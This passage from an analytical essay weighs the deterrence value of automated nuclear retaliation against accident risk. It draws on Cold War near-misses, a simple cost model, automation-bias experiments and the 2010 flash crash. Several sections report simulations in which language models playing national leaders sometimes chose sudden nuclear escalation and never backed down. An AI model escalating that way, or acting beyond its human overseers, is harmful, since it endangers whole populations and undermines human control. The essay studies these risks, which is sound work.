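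Powell's theory suggests one reason to be careful with such evidence. When it is obvious which side is more resolute, the less resolute side does not start a crisis, so its retreat never appears in the record. Researchers therefore see mainly disputes in which the balance of resolve was unclear, and these could make nuclear threats look less useful than they are. But this argument can explain away almost any number of failures, and it relies on successes that nobody can count.

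The sceptics' case is also strongest against compellence, and brinkmanship may be more useful to a state defending what it has. A defender often loses more by conceding, so *s* is larger and the defender can bear more risk. Powell thinks this is why a small nuclear state could deter the United States from trying to overthrow its government, since the regime would be fighting to survive and the United States would not. This difference in stakes may make the defender's threat believable without a machine.

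The absence of a nuclear war so far does not show that the technique is safe either. If ten crises each carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster, all ten would pass without one about 60 per cent of the time. Powell quotes Betts's warning that only hindsight makes it easy to assume deterrence guaranteed the outcome.

Johnson concludes that the risks of using chance in this way, in wars fought with AI, rule out any likely bargaining benefit. His argument is mostly deductive, as he acknowledges, and it rests on a judgement about how large the new risks are. But the arithmetic gives his caution some support. With the values used here, the prize is worth 10, so an extra 1 per cent chance of a war worth −100 to A cancels a tenth of it. A government would have to know the added risk quite precisely to be sure of gaining anything, and a threat that leaves something to chance depends on the government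 not fully controlling what happens.

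## People who stopped or doubted a nuclear launch

The argument that a human override weakens a threat assumes that a person who could stop a nuclear response would do so. Several Cold War stories seem to support this, but they describe two kinds of decision. In some, an officer doubts a false signal and believes that no attack has happened. In others, a leader knows that the other side has done something hostile but shows restraint and does not respond.

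A rival who plans to defy a threat must count on the other side not to carry it out. An officer who dismisses every false alarm but would launch without hesitation after a real attack prevents accidents and gives a rival no reason to expect restraint.

### False attacks on American screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack. So did screens at two of the command centres that received its warnings, the Pentagon's and that of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, traces the alarm to attack-simulation software that somehow got into the live display during a computer test. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact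 failure.

The screens showed 1,400 missiles. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a nuclear launch was avoided partly because tension between the superpowers was low, which made officers sceptical, and partly because radar stations detected no missiles.

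On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in routine messages about the number of incoming missiles. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the next half hour from official records. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC sent its alert crews to their bombers and tankers with orders to start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

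More false numbers followed, and at 2.39 a.m. the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command centres. According to a Senate report, all of them became convinced that the data were wrong. Yet ten minutes later the duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which involves more senior commanders, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The senators accepted that the duty officer raised the call to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks that explanation is far too generous, and it is hard to see why ending a false alarm required a more serious call. When the fault returned on 6 June, SAC sounded the alarm again and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

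These people made the opposite mistake from the one a rival would hope for. They kept following procedures that a broken display had set off, even though they could see data straight from satellites and some of the radars that showed no attack. Podvig suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the machine might have helped.

Several barriers stood between the alarm and a launch. Nobody called a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the president. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. Sagan was less reassured, because he thought officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Blair thought the safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching while under attack.

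Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him about a call at three in the morning. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, reported 250 Soviet missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

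The date of the call is uncertain. The archive's 2012 account dates it to 9 November 1979, while Podvig links it to 3 June 1980, and a figure of 2,200 does look like an error from the faulty chip. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a separate alarm on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon woke Odom about a single missile off Oregon. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the events of several nights.

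### Petrov and the Soviet warning system

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite pictures did not confirm the launches, and Petrov told the higher command post that the alarm was false.

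He had several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. He also knew the system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning programs, and the system had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

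Schwartz and Horowitz repeat a common version of the story, in which Petrov decided not to report the warning, and reporting it could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. In Podvig's account, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov's contribution was to report that it was false. He could not launch anything. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above him. Podvig thinks that even if all three had believed the alarm, Soviet leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command, which also activated Perimeter, and waited for explosions.

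Podvig's account of the procedure is persuasive, although he notes that almost no documents exist on Soviet incidents and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he called it certain that somebody higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but in his 2025 paper he called this likely. Petrov did not know what his superiors would do, and he deserves credit either way.

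The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are less famous but may have been more dangerous, because American war plans, unlike Soviet ones, allowed a launch based on a warning.

Other Soviet officers caught mistakes. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty missile-force command centres, and officers at all but one recognised it as an error. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how the system worked. The resulting alarm about a missile attack from China reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

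Nobody can clearly be credited with preventing a launch in the last well-known Russian alarm, on 25 January 1995. A radar on the Kola peninsula detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal that connects the president to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this, because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin only after the incident. Even if Yeltsin did use it, he could at most have sent the preliminary command, and nobody has suggested that he did.

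### Real provocations

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack breached the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, the American navy had found one of the submarines, B-59, and was dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Washington had described the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said nobody had passed this on to them.

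B-59 had to surface that night because its batteries had run down. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board. In his only public account, at a Moscow conference in 1997, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 cannon shells. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not understand what was happening.

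The remaining details come from other people's accounts. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

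Ketov described no vote, though popular versions often have Arkhipov casting the deciding vote among three officers in a submerged submarine. The National Security Archive (2022), which published Ketov's account and Arkhipov's talk, notes that none of the men who confirmed Savitsky's order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but he mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his own part in stopping one. He said only that it soon became clear that the plane was firing past the submarine, and that a captain might have dived on instinct, after which nobody on board would have doubted that they were at war. The archive takes this hypothetical as implicit confirmation. Arkhipov was presenting the official story and resented the press reports, so his silence is weak evidence against the other men's accounts.

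Few barriers to a launch remained. The order had to reach the torpedo officer, and the crew had to carry it out. But Podvig writes that Soviet weapons of the time had no blocking devices and that the navy gave nuclear torpedoes to the crews of the ships that carried them.

The harassment was real, but Arkhipov saw that it was not an attack. So even this case is mainly about correcting a human error. If a machine had controlled the torpedo and followed the captains' instructions literally, it would not have fired, because nobody had put a hole in the submarine.

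President Kennedy showed the clearest restraint that day. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States should respond to such a loss by attacking the missile site responsible, but he held off. The next morning Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) argues that by then both leaders had come to see accidental nuclear war as a common enemy. An automatic version of the advisers' plan would have launched the air strike. But that strike would have been conventional, so Kennedy's restraint is a limited guide to what he would have done after a nuclear attack.

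In November 1983 NATO staff held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on an unusual alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, told his commander, General Billy Minter, who asked whether to raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots advised him to watch carefully, because there was too little evidence to justify a real alert. According to Slate (2021), American officers would ordinarily have responded to such Soviet moves with similar ones.

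Perroots later learned that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, had reported Soviet fears that the exercise was cover for a real attack. In his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun a precautionary alert. A board that advised the president on intelligence called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog.

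Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was. Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. American intelligence had pointed out in a 1984 estimate that a government expecting war would have alerted far more than a few air units. Soviet generals later denied that there had been a war scare. One said that his side listened to NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real launch order.

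The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents that it says confirm that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. The two positions are partly compatible, since officials can fear a surprise attack in general without believing that a particular exercise is one. A fair reading is that a deliberate Soviet strike was unlikely, and that nobody knows how local commanders would have reacted to an American alert.

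Perroots showed restraint by advising against a response to a real Soviet alert. But he thought the Soviets were only reacting to the exercise, so his advice is poor evidence of what he would have recommended if he had believed they were about to attack.

### Orders that people distrusted

John Bordne, a former American airman, says that his unit on Okinawa received orders to launch nuclear cruise missiles on 28 October 1962. In his account, Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on a shift responsible for 32 missiles, suspected a mistake because American forces had not reached the highest level of alert. A major repeated the order. A lieutenant in charge of one crew did not accept that Bassett could overrule the major and told his men to go ahead. Bassett intervened, and nobody launched a missile.

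The story became widely known through the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015), which included the caution "if borne out as true". The Intercept (2015) then reported on an event at the United Nations where Bassett was credited with saving humanity. Bordne heard only one side of the telephone call about the lieutenant, as the passage reproduced in Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October* shows. Mindling (2025), who worked on the same type of missile in Germany, replied that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The story is too uncertain to support any conclusion. If it is true, Bassett doubted an order that made no sense, and the lieutenant is another example of someone who would have launched by mistake.

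In the summer of 1974, the Watergate scandal was about to force President Richard Nixon from office, and people around him worried about his state of mind. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly asked senior officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear launch order. No such order came, and the press reported a version of Schlesinger's request soon after Nixon resigned. No written instruction has come to light, and it is unclear how explicitly he mentioned nuclear weapons. He had no legal power to veto a president's launch order, so it is also unclear whether officers would have waited for him.

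If the story is right, Schlesinger was trying to add an informal override on the president. That would have made an irrational first strike less likely, but it might also have delayed a justified retaliation, particularly if neither Schlesinger nor Kissinger could be reached. It would also have reduced the deterrent value of a leader who might act out of rage, but only if Moscow had known about the override.

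### What near misses can show

| Case | Had the other side done something hostile? | Did the person think an attack had begun? | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD alarms, 1979 and 1980 | No | Some did in 1979, for a few minutes | Doubting a false signal |
| Petrov, 1983 | No | No | Doubting a false signal |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No | Unknown | Nobody is known to have refused anything |
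| Okinawa, 1962 (disputed) | No | No | Doubting an order |
| Arkhipov, 1962 | Yes, harassment | No, but the captain apparently did | Correcting a colleague's error |
| Perroots, 1983 | Yes, a military alert | No | Restraint, based on a mild reading of the alert |
| Kennedy and the lost plane, 1962 | Yes, a fatal attack | Yes, on one plane | Restraint |

These cases give a rival little reason to hope that a person will cancel nuclear retaliation. The two people in them who apparently believed that a major attack on their side had begun, Savitsky and Brzezinski, both wanted to strike back. This evidence is thin, because both stories are partly second-hand and neither man reached a final decision, but it fits the argument that anger and panic can make a nuclear threat believable. No nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody has had to choose whether to retaliate after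 one.

The cases are much better evidence that people can correct a machine's errors, but they don't show whether officers can tell a real attack from a false alarm. In 1979 and 1980 American command centres held some 1,500 to 2,000 of the lower-level missile conferences a year, and judged fewer than 100 events a year to be potential threats to North America. None of these events was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have had a perfect record.

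Petrov expected a real attack to be large, so he would presumably have doubted a genuine attack by five missiles too. That mistake would have mattered less in the Soviet system than in one that had to launch before the missiles arrived.

The public record of near misses is also selective. Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years. A false alarm on 28 May 1980, a forerunner of the two in June, became public only when the National Security Archive published the records in 2012. The Archive also asked for the original of Perroots's memorandum, but the CIA refused, and an American appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. Podvig thinks the most serious Soviet incidents are probably known, but he cannot be sure. Stories with a hero also spread further than routine corrections and become more dramatic as people retell them, as Petrov's has.

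Judging how close even a well-documented incident came to nuclear war requires guessing what people who never had to act would have done. Chatham House (2022), the London research institute, notes that experts disagree about what counts as a near miss and whether particular incidents were close calls. In Petrov's case, historians can study Soviet procedures to narrow the question of whether three command posts and the Soviet leadership would all have made the same mistake. Archives are unlikely to settle whether B-59's frightened crew would have obeyed Savitsky, or what Kennedy would have done after losing a warship to a nuclear torpedo.

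## The risk of accidents when the override is removed

Removing the human override makes a government's threat easier to believe, but it also prevents people from correcting errors as officers did during the false alarms of the Cold War. Whether removing it is worthwhile depends on how much defiance the more credible threat prevents and how many accidents the override would have prevented.

### Weighing deterrence against accidents

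Suppose a government has already built an automated response and has only to decide whether anyone should be able to stop it. Six quantities matter:

- *d*₀, the yearly chance of defiance if there is an override
- *d*₁, the yearly chance of defiance if there is none
- *f*, the yearly chance of a false trigger
- *s*, the share of false triggers that officers catch in time
- *B*, the loss from yielding
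- *C*, the loss from carrying out the threat

With an override, the officer cancels the response after real defiance, as in the island game, so each act of defiance costs the government *B*. A false trigger costs it *C*, but only if the officer fails to catch it. The average yearly cost is

*d*₀*B* + *f*(1 − *s*)*C*.

Without an override, the response runs whenever something triggers it, so the yearly cost is

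*d*₁*C* + *fC*.

In both cases below, *B* is 20, *C* is 1,000, the yearly chance of defiance with an override is 5 per cent, and officers catch nine out of ten false triggers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of defiance without an override (*d*₁) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance of a false trigger (*f*) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Yearly cost with an override | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 |
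| Yearly cost without an override | 1 + 10 = 11 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Cheaper choice | Keep the override | Remove it |

Removing the override is worthwhile only if *d*₀*B* − *d*₁*C*, the reduction in harm from better deterrence, is greater than *fsC*, the harm from accidents that officers would have prevented.

Defiance leads to a loss of 20 when an officer cancels the response and 1,000 when nobody can, so removing the override reduces the expected loss from defiance only if it makes defiance more than fifty times rarer. In Case 1 it makes defiance exactly fifty times rarer, which leaves that expected loss unchanged, so the government should keep the override as long as false triggers are possible.

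Even if removing the override ended defiance completely, the government would avoid only the loss of 1 a year that it now suffers by yielding. Officers prevent accident losses of 900*f* a year, so removing the override would increase total losses if *f* is above about 0.11 per cent, or one false trigger in 900 years.

The case for removal is stronger if yielding is nearly as bad as war. If *B* were 500, removal would be worthwhile in Case 1 unless the annual chance of a false trigger exceeded about 2.7 per cent. But an override weakens a threat less when yielding is so bad, so removing it would prevent less defiance.

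### Rates that nobody can measure

The two cases recommend opposite choices because they assume different rates, and no government could say with confidence which case it was in.

Nobody knows how much removing the override would reduce defiance. In the British survey experiments, automation made only a modest difference to support for crossing Putin's line. A real cabinet might be more cautious than the survey respondents, but nothing in their answers suggests that defiance would become fifty times rarer.

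The rate of false triggers is just as uncertain. Thirty years without a false trigger would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate of nearly 10 per cent a year. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 years without one.

The accident rate can't be estimated from the known false alarms either, because none of them fed into an automatic launch system. A system that waited for nuclear explosions on home soil, as Perimeter did, would have ignored them all, but one that acted on warning data might have launched in response to a false alarm.

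Engineers can test a program on thousands of simulated crises instead of waiting years for real ones. But the results are only as good as the simulations, which cannot be based on real nuclear attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz writes that this makes a hidden flaw more likely, and that the difficulty of fully validating such systems is a main obstacle to the American military adopting them.

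Large AI models are harder to check than simple rules. An inspector can read and question a rule such as "respond if sensors detect five explosions", but cannot predict a model's decisions from its billions of numerical settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, and some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict.

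Developers have since released far more capable models, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a current one would do this. Rare mistakes are still hard to rule out. To show that a model launches by mistake in fewer than one simulated crisis in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a mistake. They could do that many on a computer, but the result would cover only the kinds of crisis they had thought of.

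Hacking makes the rate of false triggers even harder to estimate. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack a warning algorithm or feed it false signals. The chance of a false trigger would then depend partly on the attackers' aims and skill, and they could wait for the worst moment. If attackers had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of setting off the system in Case 2, the annual chance of a false trigger would rise to 0.11 per cent, and the government would be better off keeping the override. This assumes the officer could detect the deception, which would be difficult if the attackers had also falsified the officer's screen.

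Horowitz also gives reasons why such fears may be exaggerated. Militaries test their systems strictly, want them to work and dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. Tired or angry people make fatal mistakes that an algorithm might avoid, and faster detection could leave leaders more time to think. He concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to choose between the two views. He sees the greatest danger when enthusiasm leads people to deploy an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems.

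### When automated systems set each other off

So far the rival has been a person who sees the threat and decides what to do. If the rival has also automated its response, a false trigger on one side produces a real attack on the other. The attacked side's machine then responds correctly, so an officer watching it would find no error to fix.

Each government's choice therefore affects the other's risk. Suppose both face the defiance rates of Case 2, but the yearly chance of a false trigger is 0.09 per cent. In the table, each government's yearly cost includes the accidents that its rival's system causes.

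| | The rival keeps its override | The rival removes its override |
|---|---|---|
| The government keeps its override | 1.18 | 1.99 |
| The government removes its override | 1.09 | 1.90 |

The government reduces its losses by 0.09 if it removes its override, whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way. If both remove their overrides, each loses 1.90 a year, compared with 1.18 if both keep them. A government that considers only its own losses may therefore remove its override, even though both sides would be better off if both kept theirs.

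Automated systems can also trigger one another when none of them has malfunctioned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares autonomous weapons in combat with the trading programs in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the program was designed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, without regard to price or time.

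High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, so this burst was a signal to sell faster. By 2.45 p.m. buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The crash wiped out almost $1 trillion in market value, and the main share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

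Kirilenko and colleagues found from trading records that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Testing each trader's program separately would therefore probably not have revealed the danger. Two countries' weapons could pose the same problem, since neither country would let the other test its software.

An automatic safeguard, rather than a person, interrupted the fall. The exchange's computer paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, wrote that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but according to the official report, the recovery did begin immediately after the pause.

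The comparison with war is limited, and most of the differences suggest that an accident would be harder to stop in war. An exchange can halt every trader at once, but nobody can do that to two hostile armed forces. Investors can profit by buying when prices fall too far, whereas few people gain by stepping between two sides that are firing at each other. However, governments can design their systems to respond far more slowly than trading programs.

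*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical military version. National leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write their red lines into the software of huge drone fleets. One border violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the exchange escalates into global war. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is. The escalation requires no false alarm, because each fleet responds to a real event, so an officer would have no error to spot and could stop it only by choosing restraint.

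In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and the results give a further reason for caution. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The side that had chosen the action knew about the accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides had high credibility. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

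Companies have since released newer models, and a program loses nothing in a simulated defeat. Still, the calculation above assumes that a more believable threat makes defiance less likely. If the rival relied on software that behaved like the models in the simulation, removing the override could increase the risk of accidents without making the rival any more restrained.

### How many errors people catch

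The calculation assumes officers catch nine in ten false triggers. They would catch fewer if they had automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. The units' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings also contributed, according to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

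Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

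People who knew a little about AI relied on it most, while those who knew less were more wary. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with slightly more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because some people switched to the right answer.

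*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

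That would mean cadets rejected about 92 per cent of the bad advice, close to the nine in ten used in the sum. But cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, which must have been most of the correct advice they received. Much of the cadets' success may therefore have come from sticking to their first answer. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing.

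An officer with an override usually sees the machine's alarm before making a judgement, so has no earlier answer to stick to. An undergraduate thesis tested a situation closer to Petrov's. It took 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants had 25 warning indicators and under two minutes to decide, and some also saw an AI's assessment of the risk. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

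Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had already seen the AI make a serious mistake. Seeing one failure in training was apparently enough to restore their scepticism. The groups were small, so the difference depends on the choices of fewer than a dozen people. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so it is also unclear whether people were deferring to a machine or to advice in general.

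In both designs people could do harm only by acting, either by changing an answer or by ordering a launch, whereas an officer with an override can do harm by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. That could make officers slower to cancel a false trigger than to refuse a mistaken order to launch.

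People may become less watchful as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a better system cut the yearly chance of a false trigger from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the share that officers catch fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the override would prevent 0.5 accidents per thousand years instead of 9. As a system becomes more reliable, its override prevents fewer accidents, and it becomes harder to notice that officers have stopped checking.

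However, officers would have to be very poor at catching false triggers for that alone to change whether removing the override is worthwhile. With the deterrence figures of Case 2, if officers catch 90 per cent of false triggers, removal is worthwhile when the yearly chance of one is below 0.10 per cent. That threshold rises to only 0.13 per cent if they catch 70 per cent, and to 0.9 per cent if they catch 10 per cent. Estimates of the false-trigger rate could easily differ by more than these thresholds do.

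### Late overrides and officers who always approve

Some critics think a last-moment override is the wrong place for human judgement. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that such overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the officer has little time, is under stress and may know no more than the machine. He gives the example of soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives. Programmers can build any systematic clues for judging a particular van into a model, he argues, and if the situation is too new even for a model with a great deal of data, a frightened person is unlikely to do better.

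Santoro proposes that people decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks, then watch during operations for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing single decisions. The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 gives the argument some support. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

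The argument is stronger for frequent battlefield decisions than for nuclear retaliation. An army that meets hundreds of vans can compare its system's judgements with what the vans contained and correct the system. A nuclear system might face its first real test once, with no chance to correct a mistake. Santoro's case also depends on the officer knowing no more than the machine, but Petrov, who had helped to refine the warning software, knew more. Whether an officer has such independent knowledge depends largely on how designers build the override.

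An officer who always approves, whether from habit, fear or orders, stops neither false triggers nor real responses. If the rival knows this, it has no reason to doubt the threat, and the government is in the same position as if it had removed the override. It loses 11 a year in Case 1 and 0.2 in Case 2.

The government is much worse off if the rival does not know that the override is gone. The rival still expects an officer to cancel the response, so it defies the threat 5 per cent of the time, and each time the response goes ahead. The yearly cost is then 60 in Case 1 and about 50 in Case 2, far more than with a working override or with none. A government could end up in this position unintentionally. Its officers might gradually stop checking a system that had always been right, or, as Kahn and colleagues warn, standing procedures might require them to rely on it more than its accuracy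 justified, while foreign governments still expected a person to cancel the response.

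## Overrides that correct errors but do not allow second thoughts

An officer who can stop an automated response can correct an error, by stopping it after a false trigger, or show restraint, by stopping it after real defiance. Preventing accidents requires only the power to correct errors, and only the power to show restraint weakens the threat, so a government would like its officers to be able to stop the response only after a false trigger.

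Schelling mentioned a similar rule at Yale, which protected instructors by denying them the power to change a grade once they had recorded it. A softer rule would let instructors correct an error in adding up the marks but not reconsider an essay's mark. An instructor who felt sorry for a student could get around it by pretending to find an addition error.

### An officer who may judge only the facts

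Suppose state A's machine will start a war ten minutes after its sensors report that state B has seized an island, unless an officer certifies that no seizure has happened. The officer is allowed only to correct errors, not to consider whether the war is worth fighting. But the machine cannot check the certificate, because its sensors have reported a seizure whether or not one happened, so a false certificate stops the war just as a true one does.

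When B really has taken the island, A loses 100 if the officer tells the truth and 20 if the officer lies. An officer who cares about A's losses will lie, and B can foresee this. Limiting the officer to reporting the facts therefore makes the threat more believable only if the officer is unwilling or afraid to lie.

Everyone would know about the lie by the next morning, when they could see B's troops on the island. But the officer would have saved A's government from a war it did not want, so the government would have more reason to blame the sensors and promote the officer than to punish them. An independent court might be stricter, and some officers would refuse to sign a false report whatever the consequences, but B cannot easily tell whether such an officer is on duty.

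*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed controls that would let a country destroy its own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Unless something limited their use, the same controls would also destroy missiles that a president had launched on purpose and then regretted launching. Test missiles usually carried explosives that could destroy them if they strayed off course, but the Strategic Air Command refused to fit these to operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to set them off, according to a passage quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. Frankel thought designers could make such a system secure against that.

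A designer could instead hide the information that makes lying useful. An officer might test the sensors every few minutes without knowing what they had reported, and the machine would ignore any sensor that failed. This officer could not show restraint, because they would never know when B had done something. But they would miss errors that only the context reveals. Petrov, for example, doubted the Soviet system's warning partly because it reported so few missiles, and this design would have hidden that number from him.

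### When a costly override still commits

If someone outside the government did punish false certificates, that punishment would be the penalty for restraint, *K*. As before, an officer who is certain of the facts will let the response run after real defiance only if *K* is above 80.

Officers are seldom certain that the defiance is real, so let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that it is. Letting the response run means a loss of 100 whether or not the defiance is real. Stopping it means no loss if the trigger was false and a loss of 20 + *K* if the defiance was real, so the officer stops the response when *q*(20 + *K*) is less than 100.

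| Penalty for stopping the response after real defiance (*K*) | The officer stops the response if *q* is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything, even 100% |
| 80 | Anything below 100% |
| 180 | Below 50% |
| 980 | Below 10% |

A penalty of 80 therefore fails at the slightest doubt, and B can create doubt by jamming a sensor or making its landing look like a malfunction. A penalty of 980 is much harder to defeat in this way, but it would also make the officer start a war over an alarm that was 85 per cent likely to be false. Better evidence would strengthen the commitment more safely than a bigger penalty, because it moves *q* closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

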